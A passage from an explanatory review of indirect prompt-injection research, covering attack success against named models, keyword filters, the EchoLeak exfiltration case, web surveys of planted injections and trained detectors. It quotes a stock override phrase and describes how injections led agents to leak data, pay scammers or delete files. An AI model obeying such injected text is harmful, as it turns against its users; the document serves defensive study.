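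The researchers then ran the attacks on language tasks such as answering questions, summarising and completing code. They told the six general-purpose models in a system message that tool data was untrusted. The seventh model, Meta SecAlign 70B, was specifically trained to resist injection and received the document in a separate untrusted role. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attacks succeeded.

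| Model | Unrelated goal | Near-target goal, error | Near-target goal, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

A model that rejects nearly every unrelated request may thus follow a third of those that change its answer in a small but damaging way. Agents showed the same pattern on AgentDojo, where attacks that aimed to introduce an error succeeded in 7.5% to 32.4% of cases, compared with 1.5% to 5.9% for attacks with unrelated goals. This comparison is less exact because the researchers counted a matching tool call as success for the first kind of attack but checked the application's resulting state for the second.

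Gong and colleagues note that their results do not show that an attacker with a fixed goal would gain from better task fit. The garden shop wants the agenda, even though it may find it easier to get a wrong meeting time into the summary. Some of the error-seeking instructions also state a falsehood, such as the wrong unit for electric current. A model might simply accept the falsehood as information, which would be a different failure from obeying an injected instruction.

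Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *TopicAttack* that attacks succeed more often when they narrow the topic gap between the surrounding text and the injected instruction, although their method also changes several other things.

### How fully the instruction states its action

No published study appears to have varied only the specificity of an injected instruction while keeping its goal, fit with the task and apparent source the same. The claim that specific instructions work better therefore rests on indirect evidence.

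The nearest test is a small experiment on GPT-4o by Debenedetti and colleagues. Their standard attack presents itself as an important message from the user to the model. They varied whether it addressed the model and identified the user by name or only in general terms:

| Names in the message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 45.8% |
| Correct user | 46.1% |
| Correct model | 44.8% |
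| Correct user and model | 47.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

Getting both names right raised the success rate by 1.9 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce with 629 test cases. Getting either name wrong cut the success rate by about half, so an attacker who has to guess at details may do better to stay vague. But the names concern who is speaking to whom, and the experiment did not vary how fully the message described the action.

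Research on ordinary prompts can't fill the gap either. *DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) compares detailed and vague prompts on reasoning tasks, starting from the hypothesis that some tasks benefit from vagueness. In such tests, the model receives a request from only one person. More detail might help the model carry out a request without making it more likely to follow an injected one.

An instruction needs enough detail for the agent to carry it out. The inbox assistant can't forward an email without a recipient, so the newsletter has to supply an address or leave the assistant to find one. Beyond that, more detail can lower the measured success rate because the agent has more to get right. One AgentDojo attack asked for two unrelated things, a booking at the most expensive hotel in Paris and an email containing the user's personal information. It never fully succeeded against GPT-4o, although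 the agent often did one of the two.

A vague instruction, by contrast, can be very easy to satisfy. One of the policy-breaking requests that Cui and colleagues tested on Llama 3 asked the model to hint at a shocking revelation without providing one. Almost any teasing sentence would count as compliance. The request succeeded 62.42% of the time, tying for the highest rate on the list with a request to suggest a false celebrity scandal. All five of the most successful requests asked for something extra in the answer, so the model could comply without abandoning the user's task.

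### Relevance and the user's voice

If specific instructions succeed more often, it may be because they look more relevant to the task or sound more like the user, not because of the detail itself.

The experiment with names favours the second possibility. A message with the wrong user's name contains more detail than one with no name, so it should have done better if detail itself helped. It did much worse, as one would expect if GPT-4o used the name as evidence about who was speaking. Ye and colleagues' 212 framings also favour this possibility. The instruction's wording, and so its specificity, was the same in every framing, but attacks succeeded more often when the instruction registered more strongly as user text.

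The reworded injections on the calendar and food-delivery sites and the near-target attacks support the idea that an injection works better when it is relevant to the user's task. This effect is hard to separate from that of sounding like the user, because users mostly ask for things related to their tasks. Relevance is also not always necessary. On Llama 3, simple attacks carrying permitted requests succeeded 71.5% of the time against the real applications that Cui and colleagues tested. In one example, a chatbot playing an anime girlfriend dropped the conversation and analysed a decade of electric car sales.

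The near-target attacks might also succeed because their goals look harmless. A wrong starting time is less alarming than a request for a password. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because some of the unrelated goals were just as mild, such as starting the answer with a fake error message, and most of the models still rejected nearly all of them.

Researchers could test this with the inbox example by keeping the goal of obtaining the agenda fixed and varying only how much of the action the newsletter spells out. They would use role probes to check that each version sounds equally like the user. They would also count any forwarding of the agenda to the shop as a success, so that the more detailed versions didn't face a stricter test. If the success rate still rose with detail, specificity would matter in its own right.

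## Keyword filters and natural phrasing

The developer of the inbox assistant could try to stop the newsletter's instruction before the model reads it. The simplest tool for this is a keyword filter, a rule that blocks text containing listed words or patterns. It checks each email on its way from the mail program to the model. If it finds a match, it drops the email, cuts out the passage or alerts someone.

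The simplest filters look for fixed phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". Many also use regular expressions, a notation that lets one rule match many similar strings, covering several verbs, several nouns and a few optional words in between. Such a filter is fast, because standard algorithms can search for thousands of phrases in a single pass through a text. It always gives the same result for the same text, and an engineer can see which rule matched.

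It would probably let the newsletter through, though, because the newsletter's request to forward an agenda to an address is the kind colleagues make every day.

### The argument against relying on keywords

The argument against keyword filters has four premises, each open to objection. A model acts on what a text means, while a filter checks how it is worded. The same meaning can be worded in indefinitely many ways, rewording an instruction takes an attacker little effort, and harmless text also contains the listed words. If all four premises are true, a filter will miss any attacker who avoids the listed words, and a longer list will block more harmless text.

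How an instruction is framed affects whether a model follows it. In Ye and colleagues' test of 212 framings, the same instruction succeeded far more often in some than in others. The wording that helped sounded like a user, and Cui and colleagues found that plain requests did better than elaborate ones. Successful attacks therefore don't need a particular wording that a filter could look for, and a filter can't block text for sounding like a normal request.

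The second premise is true of whole instructions but less true of their parts. An instruction to send data somewhere usually needs a destination, and an instruction to pay needs an account or a link. A filter can look for those, and it can also allow for synonyms. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) borrows a method that biologists use to compare mutated genetic sequences. The detector compares a text with 187 known attack phrases and finds the best-matching stretch. It gives 3 points for an identical word and 2 for a listed synonym, and subtracts 1 for an unrelated or extra word. A text that contains three words of a four-word phrase, a synonym for the fourth and one extra word scores 10, against 12 for an exact copy.

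Deepset is a collection of short inputs in which most attacks avoid the stock phrases. Ordinary patterns caught 1 of its 60 attacks. Adding the synonym method raised this to 14, with no false alarms on 56 harmless texts. But on 339 harmless texts chosen because they contain attack-like words, adding it raised false alarms from 3 to 13. For example, a request for the instructions for a chemistry demonstration can trigger one.

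Rewording may be harder than the third premise suggests. An attacker who gets no result often can't tell whether the filter blocked the text or the model ignored it, and the new wording still has to work on the model. A filter can also detect repeated attempts. Munirathinam tested one that becomes stricter with a source whose texts repeatedly score just below the threshold. After ten texts that scored 0.65 against a threshold of 0.7, it blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63 but allowed a text with the same score from another source.

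This only hinders an attacker who practises on the live system from one source. As Breitinger and colleagues pointed out, an attacker can study a commercial product in private, and the list in an open-source filter is public. Munirathinam did a single round of rewriting on 20 attacks while looking at the synonym list, and the number that the synonym detector caught fell from 19 to none. The test was small and covered one kind of attack.

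Harmless text can contain suspicious phrases, but the context often makes clear why they are there. Sewani points out in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that security writers explain attacks with the same phrases that filters use to detect them. He suggests checking whether the text is hidden from human readers, and whether it gives an AI an order or quotes one as an example.

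Even these questions don't settle every case. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands quoted later in the report. The instruction is a real one, but it appears on a page meant to prevent attacks. Classifying it correctly requires judging its purpose, which can't be done by matching words against a list.

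### What patterns catch

Munirathinam published the main measurements of pattern matching in April 2026 and extended them in July. They cover an open-source filter that Munirathinam also wrote. The table gives results for the filter's regular expressions without the synonym method or any trained detector. Open-Prompt-Injection is a set of attack templates, and Garak is a tool from Nvidia that scans models for weaknesses.

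| Test set | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 (97.8%) | None in the set |
| InjecAgent | 1,796 of 2,108 (85.2%) | Not reported |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 128 of 200 (64.0%) | 0 of 8 |
| Garak | 3,294 of 5,968 (55.2%) | Not reported |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 (48.6%) | 11 of 97 (11.3%) |
| deepset | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 0 of 56 |

The same filter therefore catches nearly all attacks or almost none, depending on who wrote them. Most attacks in LLMail-Inject are direct orders to override earlier instructions, which the filter's patterns explicitly target.

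Across the attacks in InjecAgent, Open-Prompt-Injection and Garak, the filter caught about 92% of explicit overrides and 99% of attempts to extract data, but only 37% of subtle injections, which look like legitimate requests and contain no override words. Munirathinam describes a ceiling of 35% to 45% for pattern matching on subtle injections. The individual results ranged from 12% to 75%, so the average depends heavily on which tests are included.

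The 99% figure also calls for caution because the filter recognised these attacks by features such as web addresses and account identifiers, which are common in legitimate business email. For these three test sets, the paper reports false-alarm results for only eight harmless prompts, so it doesn't establish how often the filter would flag legitimate email in a real inbox.

The false-alarm rate varies widely across the datasets where the paper measures it. The patterns flagged 3 of the 339 harmless texts that contain attack-like words, or 0.9%. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful agent tasks with harmless counterparts, they flagged 56 of 176 harmless requests, or 31.8%, and only 44 of 176 harmful ones. The harmful tasks are not injections, so missing them is not a failure. The flagged harmless requests show how easily routine administrative requests match a pattern.

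Munirathinam also tested natural phrasing directly, with 50 computer-generated business documents. Thirty of them contained an injection in the same conversational tone as the text around it. The patterns, the synonym method and a detector of changes in writing style together caught 22 of the 30 and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. They caught all 18 injections that tried to extract data, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only 3 of the 6 that tried to override instructions and 1 of the 6 that asked for the system prompt.

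Natural phrasing also defeated the style detector. It compares neighbouring stretches of 50 tokens on nine features, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters, on the theory that an injection brings a second author into the document. In an earlier test, where the injections were conspicuous orders in calm business prose, adding the detector to the patterns raised detection from 24 of 30 attacks to all 30. On the new documents, it caught none by itself.

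### False alarms when attacks are rare

A small false-positive rate can still produce a very large number of false alarms, because nearly all documents are harmless. Suppose that one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and that a filter catches 60% of injections and blocks 1% of harmless documents. Out of a million documents, 100 contain an injection and 999,900 do not:

| | Filter blocks it | Filter lets it through |
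|---|---|---|
| Document with an injection | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless document | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter blocks 10,059 documents, and only 60 of them, or 0.6%, contain an injection. At one minute per document, a person would need about 168 hours, or four working weeks, to check them all. Without that check, users would lose 9,999 harmless documents.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

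pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of documents with an injection, t is the share of injections caught and f is the false-positive rate. Catching more attacks hardly helps here. A filter that caught all 100 injections would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.6% to 1%. For half the alarms to be real at the original catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.006%.

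A narrow list of phrases can achieve that. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an archive of the public web for 3,963 phrases. They found matches on 20,350 pages and, after checking, confirmed injections on 9,676 of them. The other pages, about 10,700, had only harmless matches and made up fewer than one in 100,000 of those searched. Nearly half of the flagged pages contained a real injection, although confirmed injections were far rarer than in the example above, at about one page in 124,000.

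A developer can avoid large numbers of false alarms by listing only long, distinctive phrases, but such a list will miss more attacks. We don't know how many attacks the survey missed, because nobody examined the pages without a match.

### EchoLeak

The best-known injection worded as ordinary mail is EchoLeak. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's email, files and chats. An outsider only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material, follow the email's instruction, and put confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then requested the image without the employee clicking anything, which sent the information to the attacker.

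Microsoft had placed a trained classifier in front of the model to block injections. Ravia explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) that the classifier missed the EchoLeak email because the email read like a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI. A list of attack phrases would also have had little to match, although EchoLeak did not test a keyword filter. According to Reddy and Gujral in *EchoLeak* (2025), the classifier would have caught a version that used a stock override phrase.

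To steal information, the researchers had to word the email naturally and also defeat two rules, one that removed outside links from Copilot's answers and another that limited which sites could supply images. If either rule had held, Copilot might still have obeyed the email, but the information would not have left automatically.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the details in June, and knew of no attack on a customer. Skilled researchers developed the attack, and there is no evidence that criminals were using the same method at the time.

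### Crude attacks on the open web

A defender of keyword filters can reply that most attackers make no attempt to avoid them. Several surveys from 2026 support this.

In April, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Its researchers looked for well-known phrases, used Gemini to sort the matches and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were harmless, often because the page was teaching people about prompt injection. The remaining instructions included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away.

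A small number of the injections aimed to steal data, and several sites tried to make an agent delete the user's files. Most of these looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so it is hard to tell how many cases this added.

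The ten injections that Sewani described for the security firm Forcepoint in the same week had more alarming aims. One gave complete steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another told agents to run a command that deletes files. Others were less serious, such as one that asked for a poem about corn and one that mentioned a "flag", the usual prize in hacking exercises. Four of the ten were in comments in the page's code, four were in text hidden by its styling or markup, and one was in its metadata. Only the command to delete files was visible to human readers.

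Sewani thinks templates shared between sites point to organised tools. But neither he nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Khodayari and colleagues give the fullest counts. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers to those from Common Crawl, which brought the total to 31,206 matches. They confirmed 15,387 of these as injections, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts (roughly, sites). Some injections had more than one apparent purpose:

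| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

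In Common Crawl, the sites' own operators had placed about 81% of the injections, often to deter AI systems from collecting their content. Many of these injections are therefore not attacks in the usual sense, but they may still harm an agent's user if the agent obeys them.

The wording was very repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections. The most common one, with 3,504 copies, was a request for random numbers. The injections also lasted. When Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages, 66% of those from a year earlier already contained an injection.

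About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. In all, about 87% were invisible to human readers. Invisibility could therefore be a useful warning sign regardless of wording, although there are many legitimate reasons for a page to contain hidden text.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed ones. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection but also followed it.

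Injections succeeded in 3.9% of runs when the researchers had converted the page to plain text, compared with 1.1% when the model received the page's code, partly because the code was often too long for the model to process. But conversion also removes the markup that shows a passage was hidden, so the passage looks like ordinary text. A filter that removes hidden text therefore has to run before the conversion.

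### What a search for phrases cannot find

These surveys are good evidence that crude injections exist, but they can't establish that most injections are crude, because all three relied on stock phrases to find them. They would probably miss pages with instructions worded like the EchoLeak email, however common such pages were.

This affects several findings. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task, but many of their search phrases were variations on that kind of instruction. They suggest that defenders could gain a lot by targeting the 54 common templates, which is true for the injections they found but may not be for those they missed. Google's growth figure has a similar limit, because it would not count attackers who switched to unlisted wordings.

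Both teams say they may have missed unfamiliar wordings, and Khodayari and colleagues call their counts a lower bound. The archive also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and a site can show an injection only to AI agents.

Researchers could avoid the bias by drawing pages at random and having a model read each one in full, but this would be expensive. Explicit injections appear on one page in 124,000, so a random sample of a million pages would contain only about eight. The study would still be worth doing because it could give a first estimate of how many injections use no stock phrase.

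### Fake documentation and phishing mail

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security firm Zscaler in July 2026, describes two scams that show both styles in use. The first is a site posing as documentation for a Python library. Its hidden text and structured data present buying a $3 licence as a routine step that an agent must take to fix an error. The second is a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It uses a stock phrase about ignoring earlier directions and then claims to be the official site.

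Zscaler tested 26 models on both. In the first test, the agent could browse and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money at stake. Four models paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In the second, the models had to decide which sites to trust. No model trusted the fake site when it could also see the real one. Without the real one, GPT-5.4 trusted the fake site when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it when it appeared alone.

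These counts don't show that the natural wording worked twice as well, because they are tiny and paying for a licence is a different task from judging a website. The first scam does show that people outside research labs have begun to write injections that look like ordinary business. Zscaler linked it to ten code repositories pointing to similar sites. The scammers' cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the price of the fake licence, so they may have come from earlier scams. The site also showed the same payment options to human visitors.

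Malicious prompts also appear in harmless-looking emails, as Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported in July 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the phishing message Barracuda analysed in October 2026 looked like internal correspondence, had a trusted spam score and came from a public-sector domain. In another of Barracuda's examples, a hidden passage in an invoice email told the summarising AI to list changing a supplier's payment details as an urgent task. An employee who trusted the summary might then send money to the attacker. Such an instruction doesn't need to override anything, because an invoice summary can naturally include a task.

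### What a keyword filter is still good for

A keyword filter stops crude attacks, but it protects users less than its catch rate suggests because current models already ignore most such attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant meets 100 injections. Sixty use stock phrases and succeed 1% of the time, while 40 use natural wording and succeed 10% of the time. Without a filter, 4.6 attacks succeed on average. A filter that blocks all 60 crude attacks reduces this to 4, so it catches 60% of the attacks but prevents only 13% of the successful ones. The benefit is larger for small models, which follow crude injections more often.

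The filter is even less useful against a deliberate attacker. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and needs to succeed only once. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless recommend keeping pattern detectors up to date, and Barracuda recommends looking for override language, each as one layer among several. These views are compatible, because a simple rule that removes common attacks is worth having if nothing important depends on it.

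A filter is also useful for finding and recording attacks. A security team can learn from a match on a narrow phrase that someone may be targeting its assistant, even if the model would have ignored the text. Google's survey used phrases to narrow billions of pages down to a set small enough for a model, and then people, to examine. But if a defender tries to save money this way by sending only matching emails on to a more careful check, every injection that avoids the listed phrases skips that check.

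Exact matching works best when the defender chooses the string. Munirathinam describes giving an agent fake tools that no legitimate task requires, with names that suggest special access. If the agent tries to call one, something has almost certainly gone wrong. An attacker who rewords the instruction avoids the alarm only if the new wording also keeps the agent from trying to call a fake tool.

A short list of distinctive phrases would be a reasonable addition to the inbox assistant, with matches going to a log or a quarantine folder so that nobody loses a legitimate email. The developer shouldn't give the assistant any permission that would be unsafe without the list.

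## Trained detectors and the limits of filtering

A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from examples to label text as injection or harmless. Developers collect and label thousands of texts of each kind, and training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its labels mostly match the developers' labels. The detector combines many weak signs into a score, usually between 0 and 1, whereas a keyword filter acts on a single match. The application blocks the text if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A trained detector can therefore catch an injection that contains no stock phrase and allow a harmless text that does contain one.

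However, training rewards a detector for correct labels, whatever it bases them on. If "disregard" is common in the attacks and rare in the harmless texts, the detector can do well by reacting to the word alone, in effect building its own keyword list. This leads to over-defence, which means blocking harmless text because it resembles an attack.

### Word weights in a linear detector

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three detectors, one of them simple enough for a person to read its parameters. It turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word or pair of neighbouring words. Each number x_i is larger if the word is frequent in this text and rare in the whole collection. The score is

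1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ_i w_i x_i)))

Training sets the constant b and a weight w_i for each word or pair. A word or pair with a large positive weight pushes the score towards "injection" wherever it appears.

Common words such as "and", "the" and "you" had the largest weights, which suggests that the model partly learned the general style of the attack collection. Among words related to security or instructions, the heaviest were "tool" (5.88), "internal" (5.83), "disregard" (5.18), "system" (5.11) and "guidelines" (5.03), followed by "directives", "instructions", "context", "concealed" and "hidden", all above 4.

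Security professionals often use these words. Shire and Kim selected 872 harmless prompts about security from public collections. Words like "disregard" appeared in 23% of them, and words for systems, tools or context appeared in 39%. A request to explain why a certain override phrase is risky scored 0.72. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks scored 0.85, although it contained no override phrase.

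A linear model can hardly avoid such mistakes, because it gives a word the same weight whatever the sentence's purpose. Most trained detectors are small transformers, which process each word in its context. They could in principle tell a warning about an attack from an attack, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they do.

### NotInject and CAPTURE

Li and Liu (2024) introduced the term "over-defence" to this field in *InjecGuard* and built a test for it. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then cut the list to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini used these words to write harmless sentences, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. These 339 sentences make up NotInject, on which Munirathinam's regular expressions raised only three false alarms.

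| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless texts allowed | NotInject texts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| Fmops | 93.5% | 34.6% | 5.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked for a verdict | 79.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% |

PromptGuard allowed only 3 of the 339 texts. Its high catch rate means little because it also flagged nearly three quarters of the ordinary harmless texts.

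Li and Liu found evidence that such detectors rely on single words. When someone asked whether to ignore a warning in their code, ProtectAI's model put most of its attention on "ignore". Attention is weak evidence of influence, but Li and Liu also tested a detector of their own more directly, by giving it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. It labelled some of them as attacks, although no single token can be an attack.

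They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts around those tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject texts that it allowed rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and its catch rate rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. They called the retrained detector InjecGuard and later renamed it PIGuard. GPT-4o-mini had also written the test texts in much the same way, so the test may overstate the method's benefit.

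*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested detectors for six kinds of assistant, including shopping and travel assistants. GPT-4o reworded attacks to avoid known trigger words and wrote harmless requests that contained them. ProtectAI's detector missed 15% to 31% of the attacks and blocked 27% to 82% of the harmless requests, depending on the assistant. As a detector, GPT-4o missed 7% to 16% of the attacks and blocked 3% to 13% of the harmless requests, though it had an advantage on data it had generated.

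Some of their other figures seem to result from an error in the test. For five of the six assistants, InjecGuard missed at least 98% of the attacks and blocked at least 98% of the harmless requests, so reversing all its answers would have made it a nearly perfect detector. Fmops blocked nothing, although Li and Liu had found that it blocked most texts of every kind, including harmless ones. Swapped labels would explain both results, but not InjecGuard's more ordinary performance with the sixth assistant.

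Kholkar and Ahuja also trained detectors on their own data for three of the assistants. In matching tests, the detectors missed at most 0.2% of attacks and blocked at most 2.1% of harmless requests. On an outside collection of attacks, their approach caught only 54.8%.

Some newer classifiers do far better on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), ShieldGemma flags none of the benchmark's texts and Qwen3Guard flags at most 3.5%, while Granite's rate rises from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. But these are general safety classifiers, and NotInject contains no attacks, so a classifier that never flagged injections would get a perfect score.

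### F1 and the choice of threshold

Researchers often sum up a detector in a single number, F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision P is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks, and recall R is the share of attacks that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a test contains 100 attacks and 100 harmless texts, and the detector flags 95 attacks and 5 harmless texts, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. But F1 also depends on which harmless texts are in the test. A detector that reacts to security vocabulary will score well if the harmless texts are recipes and travel questions.

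Precision and recall also depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank attacks above harmless texts, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have a bad threshold. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, found that PromptGuard had an AUROC of 0.92 on one benchmark while blocking 89% of the harmless texts. On another benchmark, Attention Tracker, the detector based on the distraction effect, separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but missed 69% of the attacks because its threshold was in the wrong place.

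### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim set out to measure what F1 leaves out. They assembled 35,000 texts, slightly more than half of them attacks, and held back 3,918 for testing. They kept all the rewordings of a text on the same side of this split, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising a near-copy. They then added harder tests:

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Held-out | 3,918 texts similar to the training data |
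| Hard-benign | 1,472 harmless texts about security, prompts or model behaviour: 872 from public collections and 600 that the researchers wrote |
| Obfuscated | 405 attacks with disguised characters, of kinds also present in training |
| Domain shift | 2,000 medical, legal, financial and programming texts, half of them attacks |
| Structural shift | 333 harmless texts and 333 attacks, each in three unusual formats |

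Besides the linear model, they trained two small transformers, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. They also tested two ready-made injection detectors, ProtectAI's and DeBERTa-PI, and two broader safety classifiers, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B. Keyword rules served as a lower bound. The table gives averages over five training runs for the detectors they trained, and results at the default settings for the rest.

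| Detector | F1, held-out | Hard-benign texts blocked | Obfuscated attacks caught | F1, domain shift | Harmless texts blocked, structural shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.966 | 41% | 97% | 0.951 | 79% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47% | 99% | 0.889 | 78% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 38% | 99% | 0.960 | 81% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 22% | 91% | 0.910 | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80% | 97% | 0.795 | 100% |
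| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 15% | 32% | 0.190 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 18% | 48% | 0.792 | 22% |

DeBERTa-v3 has the highest F1 and blocks only 1.2% of the harmless texts in the held-out set. Yet it blocks 31.4% of the harmless security-related texts from public collections and nearly half of those the researchers wrote to be difficult. The two broader classifiers block fewer of these texts but catch fewer than half of the held-out attacks.

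The keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the held-out set and raised no false alarms there, for an F1 of 0.067. They still flagged 23% of the hard-benign set, so security vocabulary causes false alarms even when the detector isn't trained. Every detector Shire and Kim trained raised more of these false alarms than the rules did.

Under domain shift, DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of the attacks in programming texts. The linear model's main problem was blocking harmless texts, including a quarter of the legal ones. The harmless texts for structural shift come from the hard-benign set, so false positive rates were already high before the format changed, and the new formats raised them further. DeBERTa-v3 blocked 72% of these harmless texts when they were inside JSON, a format common in tool output, and 92% when they followed a prefix resembling a system prompt.

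### Why no threshold solved the problem

To see whether a better threshold would help, Shire and Kim tried values from 0 to 1 on all five runs of each detector they had trained. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on security-related texts from public collections. With F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the linear model. The lowest rate in any single run was 12.3%.

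Changing the threshold helps when the misclassified texts score close to it. In the DeBERTa-v3 run that Shire and Kim examined, 63% of the hard-benign texts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more, with few in between. Because the false alarms scored so high, a threshold that let them through would also let through many attacks. Rescaling the scores to improve calibration didn't help either, because it left their order unchanged.

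This search covered only the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained. At its default threshold, ProtectAI's detector blocked 8.3% of the same public texts, which is within the limit. But its F1 was 0.904, and choosing the threshold to maximise F1 raised it only to 0.929.

### Extra training examples

Shire and Kim then tried a remedy similar to Li and Liu's. They added 419 harmless texts with security vocabulary to the training data and retrained both transformers.

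| Harmless texts blocked | DeBERTa-v3, before | DeBERTa-v3, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The extra examples almost eliminated false alarms on texts like those the researchers had written, but barely affected false alarms on texts from elsewhere. DistilBERT's false alarm rate on those texts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but the drop was too uneven across the five runs to establish an effect. Varying the number of extra examples from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference. F1 on the held-out set stayed the same, so anyone who measured only that would have seen no change.

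The result casts doubt on over-defence scores from tests that resemble the training data, including InjecGuard's score on NotInject. Extra examples may still work. Shire and Kim did not try adding any from public conversations, which is the obvious next step.

Nor do these rates predict how many texts a detector would block in use, since that depends on how often people write about security. If one harmless text in a hundred were like the public ones in this test, DeBERTa-v3 would block about 1.5% of harmless texts overall. In a security team where half of them were, it would block about 16%. (When attacks are rare, even the lower rate means that most alarms are false.)

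The public texts are also mostly messages people typed to chatbots, where instructions are normal. DeBERTa-v3 blocked 59% of those with an explicitly instruction-like structure, such as a request to play a character, and 25% of the rest. An instruction in a newsletter is better evidence of an attack than one typed to a chatbot, so a detector that checks only tool output may have a different error rate.

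### Testing a text by its effect

A detector given only the text sometimes lacks information it needs. The same sentence asking for an agenda can be an attack in one inbox and legitimate in another, where the user has told the assistant to do whatever a colleague asks. Some detectors therefore look for a task that competes with the user's, however the attacker words it.

Known-answer detection uses a model's susceptibility to injected instructions to detect them. The detector asks a separate model to repeat a secret random string and ignore the text that follows, then supplies the suspicious text. If the string is missing from the answer, the text has probably diverted the model from its task. Formally, with model g, test instruction s, secret string k and text x, the detector flags x if k does not appear in g(s, x).

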